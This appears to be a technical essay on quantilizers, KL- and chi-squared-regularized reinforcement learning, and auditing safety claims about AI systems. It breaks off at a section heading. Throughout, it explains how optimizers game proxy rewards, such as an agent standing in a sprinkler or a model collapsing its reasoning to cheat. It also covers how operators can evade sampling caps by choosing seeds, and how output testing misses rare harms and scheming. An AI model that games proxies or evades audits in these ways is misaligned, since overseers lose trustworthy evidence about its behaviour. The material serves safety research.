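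Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that at most a fraction x of states are corrupt and that, for every δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of states have a true reward of δ or more. The agent then chooses a corrupt state with probability at most x/(1 − δ) and otherwise gets at least δ, so its average true reward is at least δ × (1 − x/(1 − δ)). This bound is highest when δ = 1 − √x, where it equals (1 − √x)². With that δ, if 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses on average at most about 0.06 per step relative to the maximum reward of 1.

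Occasionally taking random actions doesn't give the same protection. In one example, a single action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one ends up in the corrupt state almost all the time. The quantilising agent goes to each state half the time, because it chooses between states instead of actions.

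Everitt and colleagues tested the agent on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which shows a reward of 1 but is worth 0, and one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The table gives the average true reward per step. The last column gives the reward the agent would get if it chose evenly among the good and corrupt tiles.

| Good tiles | Q-learning (a standard reward maximizer) | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
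|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four good tiles, the results are close to what an even choice would give. With one good tile and δ = 0.8, the agent was on the corrupt tile nearly every time, much worse than the definition implies, and Everitt and colleagues don't explain why. The agent also has to visit every state before it chooses. For tasks where the agent can't collect reward by standing still, they define a more general agent that chooses among whole policies, but they call it unsuitable for practical use.

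### Training a model on the selected samples

A sampler that draws 1,000 actions for every one it returns uses a lot of compute. A designer can instead collect many selected actions once, train a new model to imitate them, and draw a single action from that model whenever the agent needs one. The new model needs much less compute to run, but its cap is no longer guaranteed.

As with a learned base distribution, errors on very rare actions barely affect the training loss. If γ gives an action a probability of one in a billion and the new model gives it one in a million, the ratio is 1,000, even if the new model was trained on samples from a quantilizer that caps the ratio at 100.

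A small training set causes another problem. A model that memorizes ten selected plans will repeat each about one time in ten, so if one is harmful, the agent does that harm in about a tenth of its later decisions. The average harm over all the training sets the designer might have collected is still within the cap, but the designer has only one of those sets, and the harm from that one can exceed the cap. An agent that draws a fresh pool for each decision doesn't keep repeating one unlucky draw.

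Carey built quantilizers this way, training each model on the best-scoring recorded episodes to predict the player's action from the game state.

| Game | Recorded episodes | Proxy reward | True goal | Quantilizers compared with the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901, played by hand for the experiment | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835, from Carey and a volunteer | How far the robot leans forward | Move forward without falling | Clearly better at q = 0.01 only |
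| Video Pinball | 380, from a public dataset | Game score | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers did better than the proxy maximizers on the true goal in all three games. That is a low bar, because the plain imitator beat the maximizers too. The abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but it outperformed the imitator only in Hopper. The results come from five training runs per setting. The method description gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the plots show results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, including the only value that clearly beat imitation.

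Carey writes that the theoretical guarantee may fail in practice because the quantilizers have access only to samples from the base distribution, and because the trained model only approximates the distribution it should copy. The pinball results suggest a more basic failure. A smaller q should lead to a higher proxy reward, and it did in the other two games, but pinball showed no clear trend. The trained models there weren't getting the gain in proxy reward that a quantilizer is supposed to provide.

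Hopper's success isn't evidence for the bound either. Carey's players pushed each of the robot's three joints fully one way, fully the other way or not at all. The trained models predicted the probabilities of these three choices for each joint, and the robot used the average. If players pushed a joint forward 60% of the time and backward 40% of the time, the robot would push it forward gently, which no player ever did. The probability ratio of such a movement is infinite, so the experiment doesn't test the cap, though it does show that learning from the best episodes can improve performance.

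## Checking a claim that a system is a quantilizer

Suppose a company sells a trading agent and claims that it is a 0.2-quantilizer over the behaviour of careful human traders. A buyer can watch the agent trade for months, but no single trade will establish the claim. This is because the cap of 1/q limits the ratio of the agent's probabilities to those of the base distribution, and each trade is only one draw from the agent's distribution.

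### One trade, three agents

In the example with ten trading plans, suppose the exchange has made the crash impossible, and the traders who would have tried it buy the index fund instead. The plan with the highest proxy utility is now to trade on a new earnings forecast, which 4% of human traders would do. An imitator picks it 4% of the time, a 0.2-quantilizer 20% of the time and a maximizer every time.

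Suppose all three agents pick this trade. It does the same harm whichever agent places it, but the agents have different guarantees. If the expected cost of human trading is ε, the imitator's is also ε and the quantilizer's is at most 5ε. The maximizer's can reach 25ε if all the hidden harm is in this trade. The factor of 5 comes from how the agent draws, and ε comes from the distribution it draws from, so you can't determine either from the trade alone.

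Watching the agent choose repeatedly in the same situation can expose a maximizer, which makes the forecast trade ten times out of ten. A 0.2-quantilizer would do that about once in ten million attempts. But repetition may not expose an agent that copies the quantilizer nearly all the time. Suppose that one time in 100,000 the agent does something catastrophic that human traders do one time in a billion. Its probability ratio for that action is 10,000, far above the cap of 5, yet a buyer who watches 30,000 trades has a 74% chance of never seeing it.

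Computer scientists face almost the same problem with differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about people. Under its strictest form, changing one person's record can change the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor, so the guarantee is also a cap on a probability ratio. Gilbert and McMillan prove in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (2018) that no finite number of queries is enough to verify this cap without other access to the algorithm. An output too rare to appear in the test may exceed the cap by any factor.

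Testers can verify a weaker guarantee, which allows every event a little extra probability on top of the cap, but they need nearly as many queries as there are possible outputs, which is infeasible for long texts. If the owner also supplies a description of the algorithm, testers can check the strict cap, and the number of queries they need depends on the probability of the rarest output. With ten possible outputs, the rarest having a probability of 0.01, Gilbert and McMillan's method takes roughly two million queries, ignoring a constant factor, to check the cap to within about 10%. They conclude that either the tester has to accept the weaker guarantee or the owner has to disclose more.

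### What a run of clean outputs is worth

Output testing can put an upper limit on the probability of a particular harm. If the harm appears in none of N independent draws, the 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N, as it is for draws from γ. A limit of one in 10,000 therefore takes 29,956 clean draws. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version, which splits the 5% chance of error between an upper and a lower limit and gives an upper limit of about 3.7/N.

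The tester has to recognize the harm. If the judge misses half of the harmful outputs, the same 30,000 draws support a limit of only one in 5,000. The draws also have to be independent and cover the situations that matter, since 30,000 runs on one prompt measure the risk on that prompt only. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an example of how easily people overcount independent tests. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals, partly because it failed 11 tests of awareness of its own situation. The reviewers found that nine of these were variations on one task, in which the model has to notice that it must edit a configuration file.

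Conditions must also stay the same after the test. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to one prompt at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how much misbehaviour testing can miss when real prompts differ from test prompts. Suppose a model either always or never misbehaves on one kind of prompt, and never misbehaves on others. That kind makes up one in a million test prompts but one in ten real ones, so the model's rate of misbehaviour in use is either 0 or 10%. After 10,000 test prompts, any method of estimating that rate will be off by at least 2.5 percentage points on average in the worst case. More testing of the same sort barely helps, because the tests almost never include those prompts.

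For severe harms, testing takes an impractical number of draws even if nothing changes. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, engineers usually have to demonstrate a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause such harms, and no known method can do this by testing outputs alone. It would take three billion clean draws. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, likewise warn that a well-behaved language model's unsafe outputs may be too rare to appear under any feasible sampling budget.

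Testing the base distribution and relying on the cap can be more efficient than testing the quantilizer's outputs, depending on whether draws or judgments are scarce. Suppose each output of a 0.01-quantilizer takes 1,000 draws from the base model. Testing 30,000 outputs then takes 30 million draws but only 30,000 judgments. Testing the base takes only the 3 million clean draws calculated earlier, but somebody has to judge every one. The base test also can't be relied on if the quantilizer doesn't actually obey the cap.

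A clean test result covers only the harms the judge was looking for, in the situations the tester tried. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this with ordinary software testing, where passing a test establishes nothing about the paths through the program that the test didn't run. No list of tests can cover as much as the quantilizer's bound, which applies to every non-negative cost, including harms nobody has thought of.

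### What outputs can refute

Disproving a claim that a system is a quantilizer is much easier than proving it. *DP-Auditorium* (2023), a software library for testing privacy guarantees, explains that an algorithm that fails the test can't have the guarantee, but passing isn't enough to conclude that it does.

The basic test uses the event version of the bound, which says that an event with probability p under γ has probability at most p/q under a quantilizer. The tester writes down such an event before running the system. If p is one in 10,000 and q is 0.01, the event has at most a 1% chance of happening in each run, or an average of at most 10 times in 1,000 independent runs. If it happens 25 times, the tester can reject the claim, because a real quantilizer has less than a one in 10,000 chance of producing 25 or more. The test requires p to be less than q, because otherwise no result could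 contradict the claim.

A very high proxy score is a good event to test because nobody has to judge whether an output is harmful. The tester draws a large sample from γ, scores it, and finds the score that only the top 0.1% exceed. A 0.01-quantilizer should beat that score at most 10% of the time. If the company is secretly returning the best of 1,000 draws, the system will beat it 63% of the time, so 50 outputs are plenty to tell the difference.

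The tester usually has to estimate p as well, and should use the upper end of the estimate. If an event never occurred in a million draws from γ, its probability under γ is below about three in a million, so a 0.01-quantilizer should cause it in fewer than about three of every 10,000 runs. Seeing it twice in 100 runs would be very strong evidence against the claim, and once would be suggestive.

Writing the event down in advance matters most with long texts. If a text has 500 tokens and each had a probability of one half, the whole text has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, and dividing by q = 0.01 hardly changes that. This isn't evidence that the system is not a quantilizer, because every long text is improbable and an imitator would produce something equally improbable every time. The auditor could instead decide beforehand to count texts that are less probable than 99.9% of the texts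 drawn from γ. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, these should make up at most a tenth of the outputs.

Another test, which needs no list of events, is to look for repeated outputs. The chance that two independent draws are identical is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the outputs. A quantilizer gives each output at most 1/q times its probability under γ, so this sum is at most 1/q² times as large as it is for γ. If two draws from γ match one time in a billion and q is 0.01, two outputs of the quantilizer match at most one time in 100,000. A set of 100 outputs contains 4,950 pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is at most 0.05, and even one exact repeat is evidence against the claim.

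This test doesn't work for the ten trading plans, because two human traders choose the same plan 14% of the time, and 25 times that is more than 1, which no match rate can exceed. It also misses a maximizer that rewords the same plan each time. The tester can address this by counting outputs that propose the same plan as matches, as long as the same rule applies to the draws from γ.

Tests like these are worth running because people do make false claims, often by accident. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023) notes that even simple privacy algorithms have come with false guarantees, and that an early method of catching them drew about 500,000 outputs. According to *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), earlier techniques needed millions of samples to detect some of the violations in one such algorithm.

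### What to inspect

Outputs can't establish the cap, so the evidence for it has to come from the procedure. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) reaches the same conclusion about privacy and recommends sound design principles, code audits, a mathematical model with a proof, and tests that the code matches the model. The quantilizer already has a short proof, so the remaining task is to check that the running system meets the proof's conditions.

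| Check | What should be true | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling code | It picks uniformly from the top k of n draws | Given a made-up pool, it favours some of the top k items |
| Number of draws | n and k match the claimed cap of n/k | Logs or computing bills imply more draws per output; too many outputs have extreme scores |
| Random numbers | The operator can't choose or discard them | A replay gives a different choice; seeds are missing from the log; outputs repeat |
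| Base model | Weights, prompt and settings match those behind the estimate of ε | A trusted copy with the same seed writes different text |
| Ranking score | It is the stated score, and computing it has no side effects | Recomputed scores change the ranking; plans have effects before the agent has chosen one |
| Filters and retries | Nothing selects again after the draw | The log contains more outputs than the agent carried out |
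| Evidence for ε | It comes from the same γ, with enough draws and a competent judge | Fresh draws from γ contain more harm than the estimate allows |

The sampling code is the easiest part to test, because it can be run without the language model. A tester can run it 10,000 times on the same 1,000 numbered items with invented scores. With k = 10, each of the top ten items should come up about 1,000 times, usually within 60 of that, and no other item should come up. Code that performs best-of-n instead will return the top item every time.

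The auditor has to test the version that is running. *Lessons from External Review* describes how, in 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million.

Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If an operator tries 50 seeds and keeps the output they like best, this extra selection raises the cap from 100 to as much as 5,000, even though each run would pass inspection. The auditor can prevent this by supplying the seeds after the operator has fixed the prompt and the code.

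Seeds also make it possible to check the base model. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) rerun a text through a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and compare the tokens. Small numerical differences between computers prevent a perfect match, but over 98% of tokens agree when the provider is honest. Within 300 tokens, the method reliably detected a model whose weights were stored at much lower precision. Detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 took a few thousand tokens in one model, and was harder in another when the provider and the verifier used different hardware.

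Such checks also catch honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens. In a quantilizer, that bug would badly distort the base distribution. If the blocked token had a probability of 0.9, every other token would become ten times as probable, and this could happen again at each step. An estimate of ε made before the bug would no longer apply.

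To check a whole decision this way, the operator has to keep all 1,000 draws, including the discarded ones, so that the auditor can replay them, recompute the scores and repeat the choice. Consistent-looking records aren't enough, because an operator could pick an output by hand and then invent a pool around it. Karvonen and colleagues point out the same weakness in methods that compare a model's internal activity with its text, which prove that the model could have processed the text but not that it wrote it. The shared seed removes most of this weakness. Replaying is also often three to five times faster than generating the text.

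The ranking score is the only item that can be wrong without affecting the cap, as long as computing it is harmless. If the scorer tests plans by carrying them out, for example by running each proposed program on a live system, all 1,000 draws take effect. The trials alone can then have an expected cost of 1,000ε, compared with the claimed bound of 100ε.

To check ε, the auditor can draw fresh samples from γ or use the deliberate search described earlier, which gives a lower limit on ε. Nazeri and colleagues carry out such a search by steering the model towards harmful continuations of a prompt. If the total probability of the harmful texts the search finds is higher than the company's figure, that figure is too low, provided the judge labelled the texts correctly.

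The auditor also needs to know what the system includes. One complaint in *Lessons from External Review* is that Google DeepMind didn't specify whether its claim covered only the model or also its tools, memory and surrounding software. If a program calls a quantilizer 20 times and combines the results, the cap of 1/q no longer applies to the combination, even if the quantilizer itself works correctly.

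An inspection also goes out of date. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. They also describe q as a knob that seems to improve performance as you turn it, while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. An operator under commercial pressure will want to turn it, so the auditor should read q from the running system at each inspection, not from an earlier report.

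### The action in hand

A bound on average cost doesn't establish whether a particular action is harmful. Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe, and you don't have to trust any particular apple. But that doesn't settle whether the apple you picked is the rotten one.

When inspecting an action can show whether it is harmful, inspection is better than relying on the bound. The bound is for actions that nobody can judge reliably, such as a program too long to review properly. Suppose the base distribution γ produces a harmful program one time in 10,000 and q is 0.01. Before anyone reads the quantilizer's program, the chance that it is harmful is at most 1%. This limit applies to a single program, so it is meaningful even if the agent runs only once.

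A review then changes the figure. If the reviewer flags 90% of harmful programs and 5% of harmless ones, the chance that this program is harmful is at most about 15% if it is flagged and at most about 0.1% if it is not. The reviewer's error rates should be measured on programs that scored well on the proxy, because harmful programs with high scores may be harder to spot. An agent that discards flagged programs and draws again needs a higher cap, about 1.06 times the original if the reviewer flags 6% of its outputs.

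The objection is right that once the agent has crashed the market, the company can't defend the trade by citing the bound or the low probability of a crash. But the crash doesn't prove that the company lied about the system being a quantilizer. In the original trading example, a genuine 0.2-quantilizer causes a crash in one of every twenty decisions on average. To find out whether this crash was one of those, a buyer has to check the seed, the code and the discarded draws.

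## Replacing the sampler with KL-regularized reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also avoids drawing many actions for every one the agent takes. The designer trains the model until its ordinary outputs score well, after which each decision needs only one draw. To keep the model near the base distribution γ, the designer can subtract a penalty for its KL divergence from γ. Like a quantilizer, the trained model favours high-scoring actions and stays close to γ. But the penalty limits the average logarithm of the probability ratios, whereas the bound ε/q depends on the largest ratio.

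### The objective and its exact optimum

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, give the usual objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences supplies the score. In the notation used here, the designer looks for the policy π that maximizes

(expected U under π) − β × KL(π‖γ).

The weight β is the increase in expected proxy utility needed to justify one more nat of KL divergence from the base distribution. With β = 0.2, an additional nat improves the objective only if it raises the expected score by more than 0.2.

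This objective has an exact solution. Let Z be the average of exp(U(a)/β) under γ. The best policy, π*, gives each action the probability

π*(a) = γ(a) × exp(U(a)/β) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see that no policy does better, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives U(a) = β ln(π*(a)/γ(a)) + β ln Z. Average this over the actions of any policy π, then subtract β × KL(π‖γ):

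(expected U under π) − β × KL(π‖γ) = β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest at π = π*. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) derives the same equivalence between maximizing the penalized reward and minimizing the KL divergence from π*.

π* has the highest expected proxy utility among all policies whose KL divergence from γ is no greater than its own. A quantilizer likewise has the highest expected proxy utility among policies whose probability ratio to γ stays under a cap. But a quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, while π* also uses their size and gives some probability to every action that γ might take.

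### A cap when the scores are bounded

The probability ratio of an action under π* is exp(U(a)/β)/Z. In the favourable case for replacing the sampler, every score lies between 0 and 1. Each term in the average Z is then at least 1, so Z is too, and no ratio can exceed exp(1/β), which is about 148 at β = 0.2. The original proof applies with 148 in place of 1/q, so the expected cost is at most 148ε, and an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the base distribution has a probability of at most 0.015% under π*.

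The cap rises steeply as β falls, from 7.4 at β = 0.5 to about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 485 million at β = 0.05. For scores with a different range, the cap is exp(R/β), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest score.

In the original trading example, the scores run from −10,000 to 90,000 dollars, so β = 20,000 dollars again caps the probability ratio at 148. The optimal policy crashes the market 39% of the time, 39 times the base distribution's rate. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is 1.16 nats, less than the 0.2-quantilizer's 1.44, yet it is nearly eight times as likely to cause a crash. Its expected profit is about 40,000 dollars and its expected cost is 388,000.

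A designer can lower the cap by clipping the score. If plans scoring above 20,000 dollars count as 20,000, the range shrinks to 30,000 dollars and the cap falls to 4.5. The agent then sets off the crash 1.9% of the time. Its expected profit is about 9,800 dollars, roughly half that of the 0.2-quantilizer, which has almost the same cap, 5.

KL-regularized reinforcement learning is most like quantilization when answers are scored pass or fail. Developers now train many reasoning models this way, rewarding an answer if a program can confirm that it is right, which they call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Suppose a tenth of the base model's answers pass. At β = 0.2 the optimal policy passes 94% of the time, so each passing answer is 9.4 times as likely as under the base model. As β shrinks towards zero, this ratio rises towards 10. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* describes this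 limit as the reference policy restricted to its successful outputs, which is exactly a quantilizer with q = 0.1. In general, if the base model's pass rate is p, the optimal policy makes no answer more than 1/p times as likely as the base model does, however small β is.

### Why training may miss the optimum

All of this applies to π*, which training only approximates. Suppose β = 0.2 and training ends with an objective 0.002 below the best possible value. By the equation above, the trained policy is then 0.002/0.2 = 0.01 nats from π*. At that distance, an event with probability 0.01% under π* can have probability 0.38% under the trained policy, about 38 times as much.

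Training also tends to narrow a model's behaviour more than the formula implies. Under π*, two answers with the same score keep the relative frequencies they had in the base model. But *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that language models trained with RLVR produce less varied outputs. If the trained model always repeats a single passing answer a, that answer's probability ratio is 1/γ(a), which is enormous for a long text.

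The algorithm may not be penalizing the right quantity. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that standard RLHF subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO usually adds it directly to the training loss. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that this placement gives the penalty a different gradient from that of KL(π‖γ). When the model being trained also generated the samples, the gradient is that of KL(γ‖π), which averages over the base distribution's actions instead of the policy's.

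Exchanging the two distributions in the KL penalty removes the exp(1/β) limit on how much a policy can multiply an action's base probability. Suppose one action has a base probability of one in a million and scores 1, everything else scores 0, and β = 0.2. Under the usual penalty, the best policy takes that action about 0.015% of the time. Under the exchanged penalty, a policy that takes it with probability x has to scale down the probability of every other action by a factor of about 1 − x, which gives a KL divergence of about ln(1/(1 − x)) nats. The best trade-off between score and penalty is x = 0.8, and the penalty is almost the same however rare the action was under the base distribution.

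GRPO also standardizes rewards within each group, so the effective strength of β varies by question. If one response in a group of 16 passes, the standardized rewards for a pass and a fail differ by about 4. If half pass, they differ by 2, so the same β restrains the model less on the harder question.

Missing the optimum can make a model safer in one respect. Training reinforces only what the model happens to produce, so the model may never come across a one-in-a-million exploit. *SAGE* (2026) treats this as a defect, since rare lines of reasoning may be correct. A designer worried about hidden harm would welcome it, but the protection depends on luck and on the length of training.

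### What a budget of 4.6 nats permits

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has no probability ratio above 100, so its KL divergence from γ can't exceed ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. But a policy within 4.6 nats of γ can be more dangerous than that quantilizer, because it can make rare events far more than 100 times as likely as they are under γ.

Take an event with probability p under γ. The cheapest way to raise its probability to x is to scale up every action in the event by the same factor, and scale down all the others by the same factor. The resulting KL divergence depends on only two outcomes, the event happening or not:

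KL = x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

If the event has probability p = 0.000001 under the base distribution and x = 0.38 under the policy, the KL divergence is 0.38 × ln(380,000) + 0.62 × ln(0.62) ≈ 4.88 − 0.30 ≈ 4.59 nats, which is within the budget. The policy may therefore cause the event 38% of the time, while the quantilizer causes it at most 0.01% of the time.

| Probability under γ | Limit for a 0.01-quantilizer | Limit for a policy with 4.6 nats |
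|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 75% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 25% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.00000001% | 18% |

Making an event a million times rarer under the base distribution makes the quantilizer's limit on its probability a million times lower. The limit from a KL budget falls far less, because it depends on the rarity only through its logarithm. Holding a one-in-a-million event to a probability of 0.01% would require a budget of about 0.00036 nats, which is too small for useful training because it would let a policy raise a 50% chance of success only to about 51%.

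The KL budget limits which changes a policy can make, but a policy trained with a KL penalty has an incentive to make a change only if the gain in score outweighs the penalty. Raising the event's probability to 38% is optimal only if the event scores 13.3β higher than everything else. If scores lie between 0 and 1, this requires a β of 0.075 or lower. If scores are unbounded, no value of β rules it out.

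### The bound on expected cost that KL gives

A limit on KL divergence does imply a bound on expected cost, and the earlier equation already contains it. Replace U/β with λc, where λ is any positive number. Since the right-hand side can't exceed its value at the optimum, every policy satisfies

expected c under π ≤ (KL(π‖γ) + ln M) / λ,

where M is the average of exp(λc) under γ. Mathematicians call this the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. The designer may use whichever λ gives the lowest bound.

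This works well if large costs are rare enough. Suppose the cost of an action drawn from the base distribution follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that a cost above 10 occurs about once in 22,000 draws. A policy with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the base distribution then has an expected cost of at most 7.6, using λ = 0.87. A 0.01-quantilizer could have an expected cost as high as 5.6 if it kept exactly the costliest 1% of actions.

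The KL bound is much weaker for rare catastrophes. If a one-in-a-million catastrophe costs 1,000,000 and everything else costs nothing, ε is 1 and the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100. With the best choice of λ, the KL bound is about 380,000, the same 38% as before, and a policy can reach it.

The average M must also be finite for some λ, whereas the quantilizer's bound needs only a finite ε. If the probability of extreme costs falls more slowly than any exponential, M is infinite for every λ, and no KL budget above zero limits the expected cost.

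Even when M is finite, it is harder to estimate than ε because it gives even more weight to the worst cases. In the catastrophe example, 10,000 draws from γ almost certainly contain no catastrophe, so the estimate of M would be 1 for every λ. A designer could then make the calculated bound as small as they liked by choosing a large enough λ.

### KL over many steps

The KL divergence for a text is the sum of the KL divergences at each token, averaged over the texts the policy writes. A policy that diverges from γ by 0.0046 nats on each of 1,000 tokens has a total of 4.6 nats. So does a policy that copies γ for 999 tokens and, for the remaining one, always picks a token to which γ gives 1% probability. If that token decides whether a program deletes a file, the two policies are very different despite having the same total.

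*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) relies on this addition as a safeguard. It proves that a model that changes its reasoning by at least a fixed amount at a constant fraction of positions incurs a KL penalty proportional to the length of the reasoning. This heavily penalizes a model that cheats by collapsing its reasoning so that all its answers agree. A cheat that needs only one unusual token incurs a much smaller penalty. A harmless change of style at 0.01 nats per token adds 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, more than twice the penalty for the decisive token.

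A separate KL limit for each step fails in the same way as a separate ratio cap. In the example of 20 sell orders that together set off a crash, making every order a sale adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per order, or 13.9 nats in total, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million event certain.

### Three ways to limit the distance from γ

Chi-squared divergence (χ²) lies between the two measures used so far. It is the average probability ratio over the policy's own actions, minus 1. KL averages the logarithms of these ratios, so very large ratios weigh much more in χ². If the policy raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 38%, that event enters the KL average as a log ratio of about 12.8 and the χ² average as a ratio of 380,000.

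The table gives each measure the largest value that a 0.01-quantilizer can reach, then shows what a policy within that limit might do.

| | Ratio cap | χ² | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 100 | 99 | 4.6 nats |
| Bound on expected cost | 100ε | ε + √(99 × variance of c under γ) | (4.6 + ln M)/λ |
| What must be finite under γ | The average of c | The variance of c | The average of exp(λc) for some λ > 0 |
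| Highest probability of a one-in-a-million event | 0.01% | 1% | 38% |
| Separate limits at each step | Multiply | Multiply, after adding 1 | Add |

A ratio cap of 100 implies that χ² is at most 99, which implies that KL is at most about 4.6 nats. A bound on KL does not generally bound χ², and a bound on χ² does not generally cap the ratio.

After training, a designer can still cap the ratio of the policy's probability for a text to the base model's, provided both probabilities can be computed. The designer discards any output whose ratio exceeds 100 and draws again. If 90% of the policy's outputs pass this check, no output's final ratio exceeds 100/0.9 ≈ 111. After heavy training, however, nearly every long text the policy produces may have a ratio above 100, and the filter would then reject almost everything.

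### Regularizing where the policy ends up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that developers should replace the usual KL penalty with one based on χ². In their account, a designer imagines ordinary behaviour and chooses a proxy that correlates with the goal there. In normal traffic, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. They call a proxy correlated if its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy gets.

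Their penalty applies to a policy's occupancy measure, which is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. They measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations and prove that

gain in V ≥ (1/ρ) × (gain in U − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)).

Here χ² compares the occupancy measures of the policy and the base policy, and the policy must never do anything the base policy never does. With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 4, a policy that gains 2 standard deviations on the proxy gains at least 1 standard deviation in true reward. A policy that gains only 1 on the proxy might lose up to a quarter of a standard deviation in true reward.

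The proof standardizes both rewards and considers U − ρV, which has mean zero and variance 1 − ρ² under the base policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also gives the χ² bound on expected cost in the table, limits how far this mean can move under another policy. Since the base policy has a guaranteed gain of zero, maximizing the right-hand side never gives a policy worse than the base policy. However, Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which some policy improves both rewards but the guaranteed gain never rises above zero.

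The designer also has to know ρ, which is hard to estimate for the same reason as ε. When one trader in 10,000 would crash the market, the correlation ρ between profit and true utility is about 0.48. If the designer's sample of plans contains no crash, the estimate of ρ is 1. The theorem's recommended penalty is proportional to √(1 − ρ²), so the designer would set it to zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalizing only how a policy's choice of action at each step differs from the base policy's can't guarantee safety, whichever of a broad family of divergences the designer uses. Small differences in action can add up to a large difference in outcome. Suppose the base policy leaves a good state with probability 1% at each step, a new policy leaves with probability 2%, and neither can return. The two differ by about 0.004 nats per step, but if the discount makes the first hundred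 or so steps count most, the share of time in the good state drops from about a half to a third.

The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that receives one prompt and writes one response. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as developers train language-model agents on long conversations and tool use.

They tested the idea in five environments:

- In traffic control, the proxy is average speed. The hacking policy blocks on-ramps so that cars on the highway move freely.
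- In pandemic mitigation, the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- In glucose monitoring, the proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In the RLHF test, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the truth.
- In a small grid world, a robot that should water tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered.

Nobody can calculate the occupancy ratio directly, so a second network learns to estimate it by telling the two policies' behaviour apart. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. The occupancy columns use both states and actions.

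| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

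Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than its base policy. In glucose monitoring, nearly all of the improvement came from penalizing occupancy instead of actions, and the choice between KL and χ² made little difference. In the grid world, most of the improvement came from using χ² instead of KL. The pandemic result depends on the version of the penalty, since a KL penalty on states alone reached −10.24, better than either χ² penalty. The evidence from language models is weak because the difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

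These figures also overstate how well every method would do in practice, because they use the best penalty weight for each, judged by the true reward, which a real designer can't see. Laidlaw and colleagues do find that χ² and occupancy penalties work over a wider range of weights, which would help someone who has to guess the weight.

### What early measurements of the penalty found

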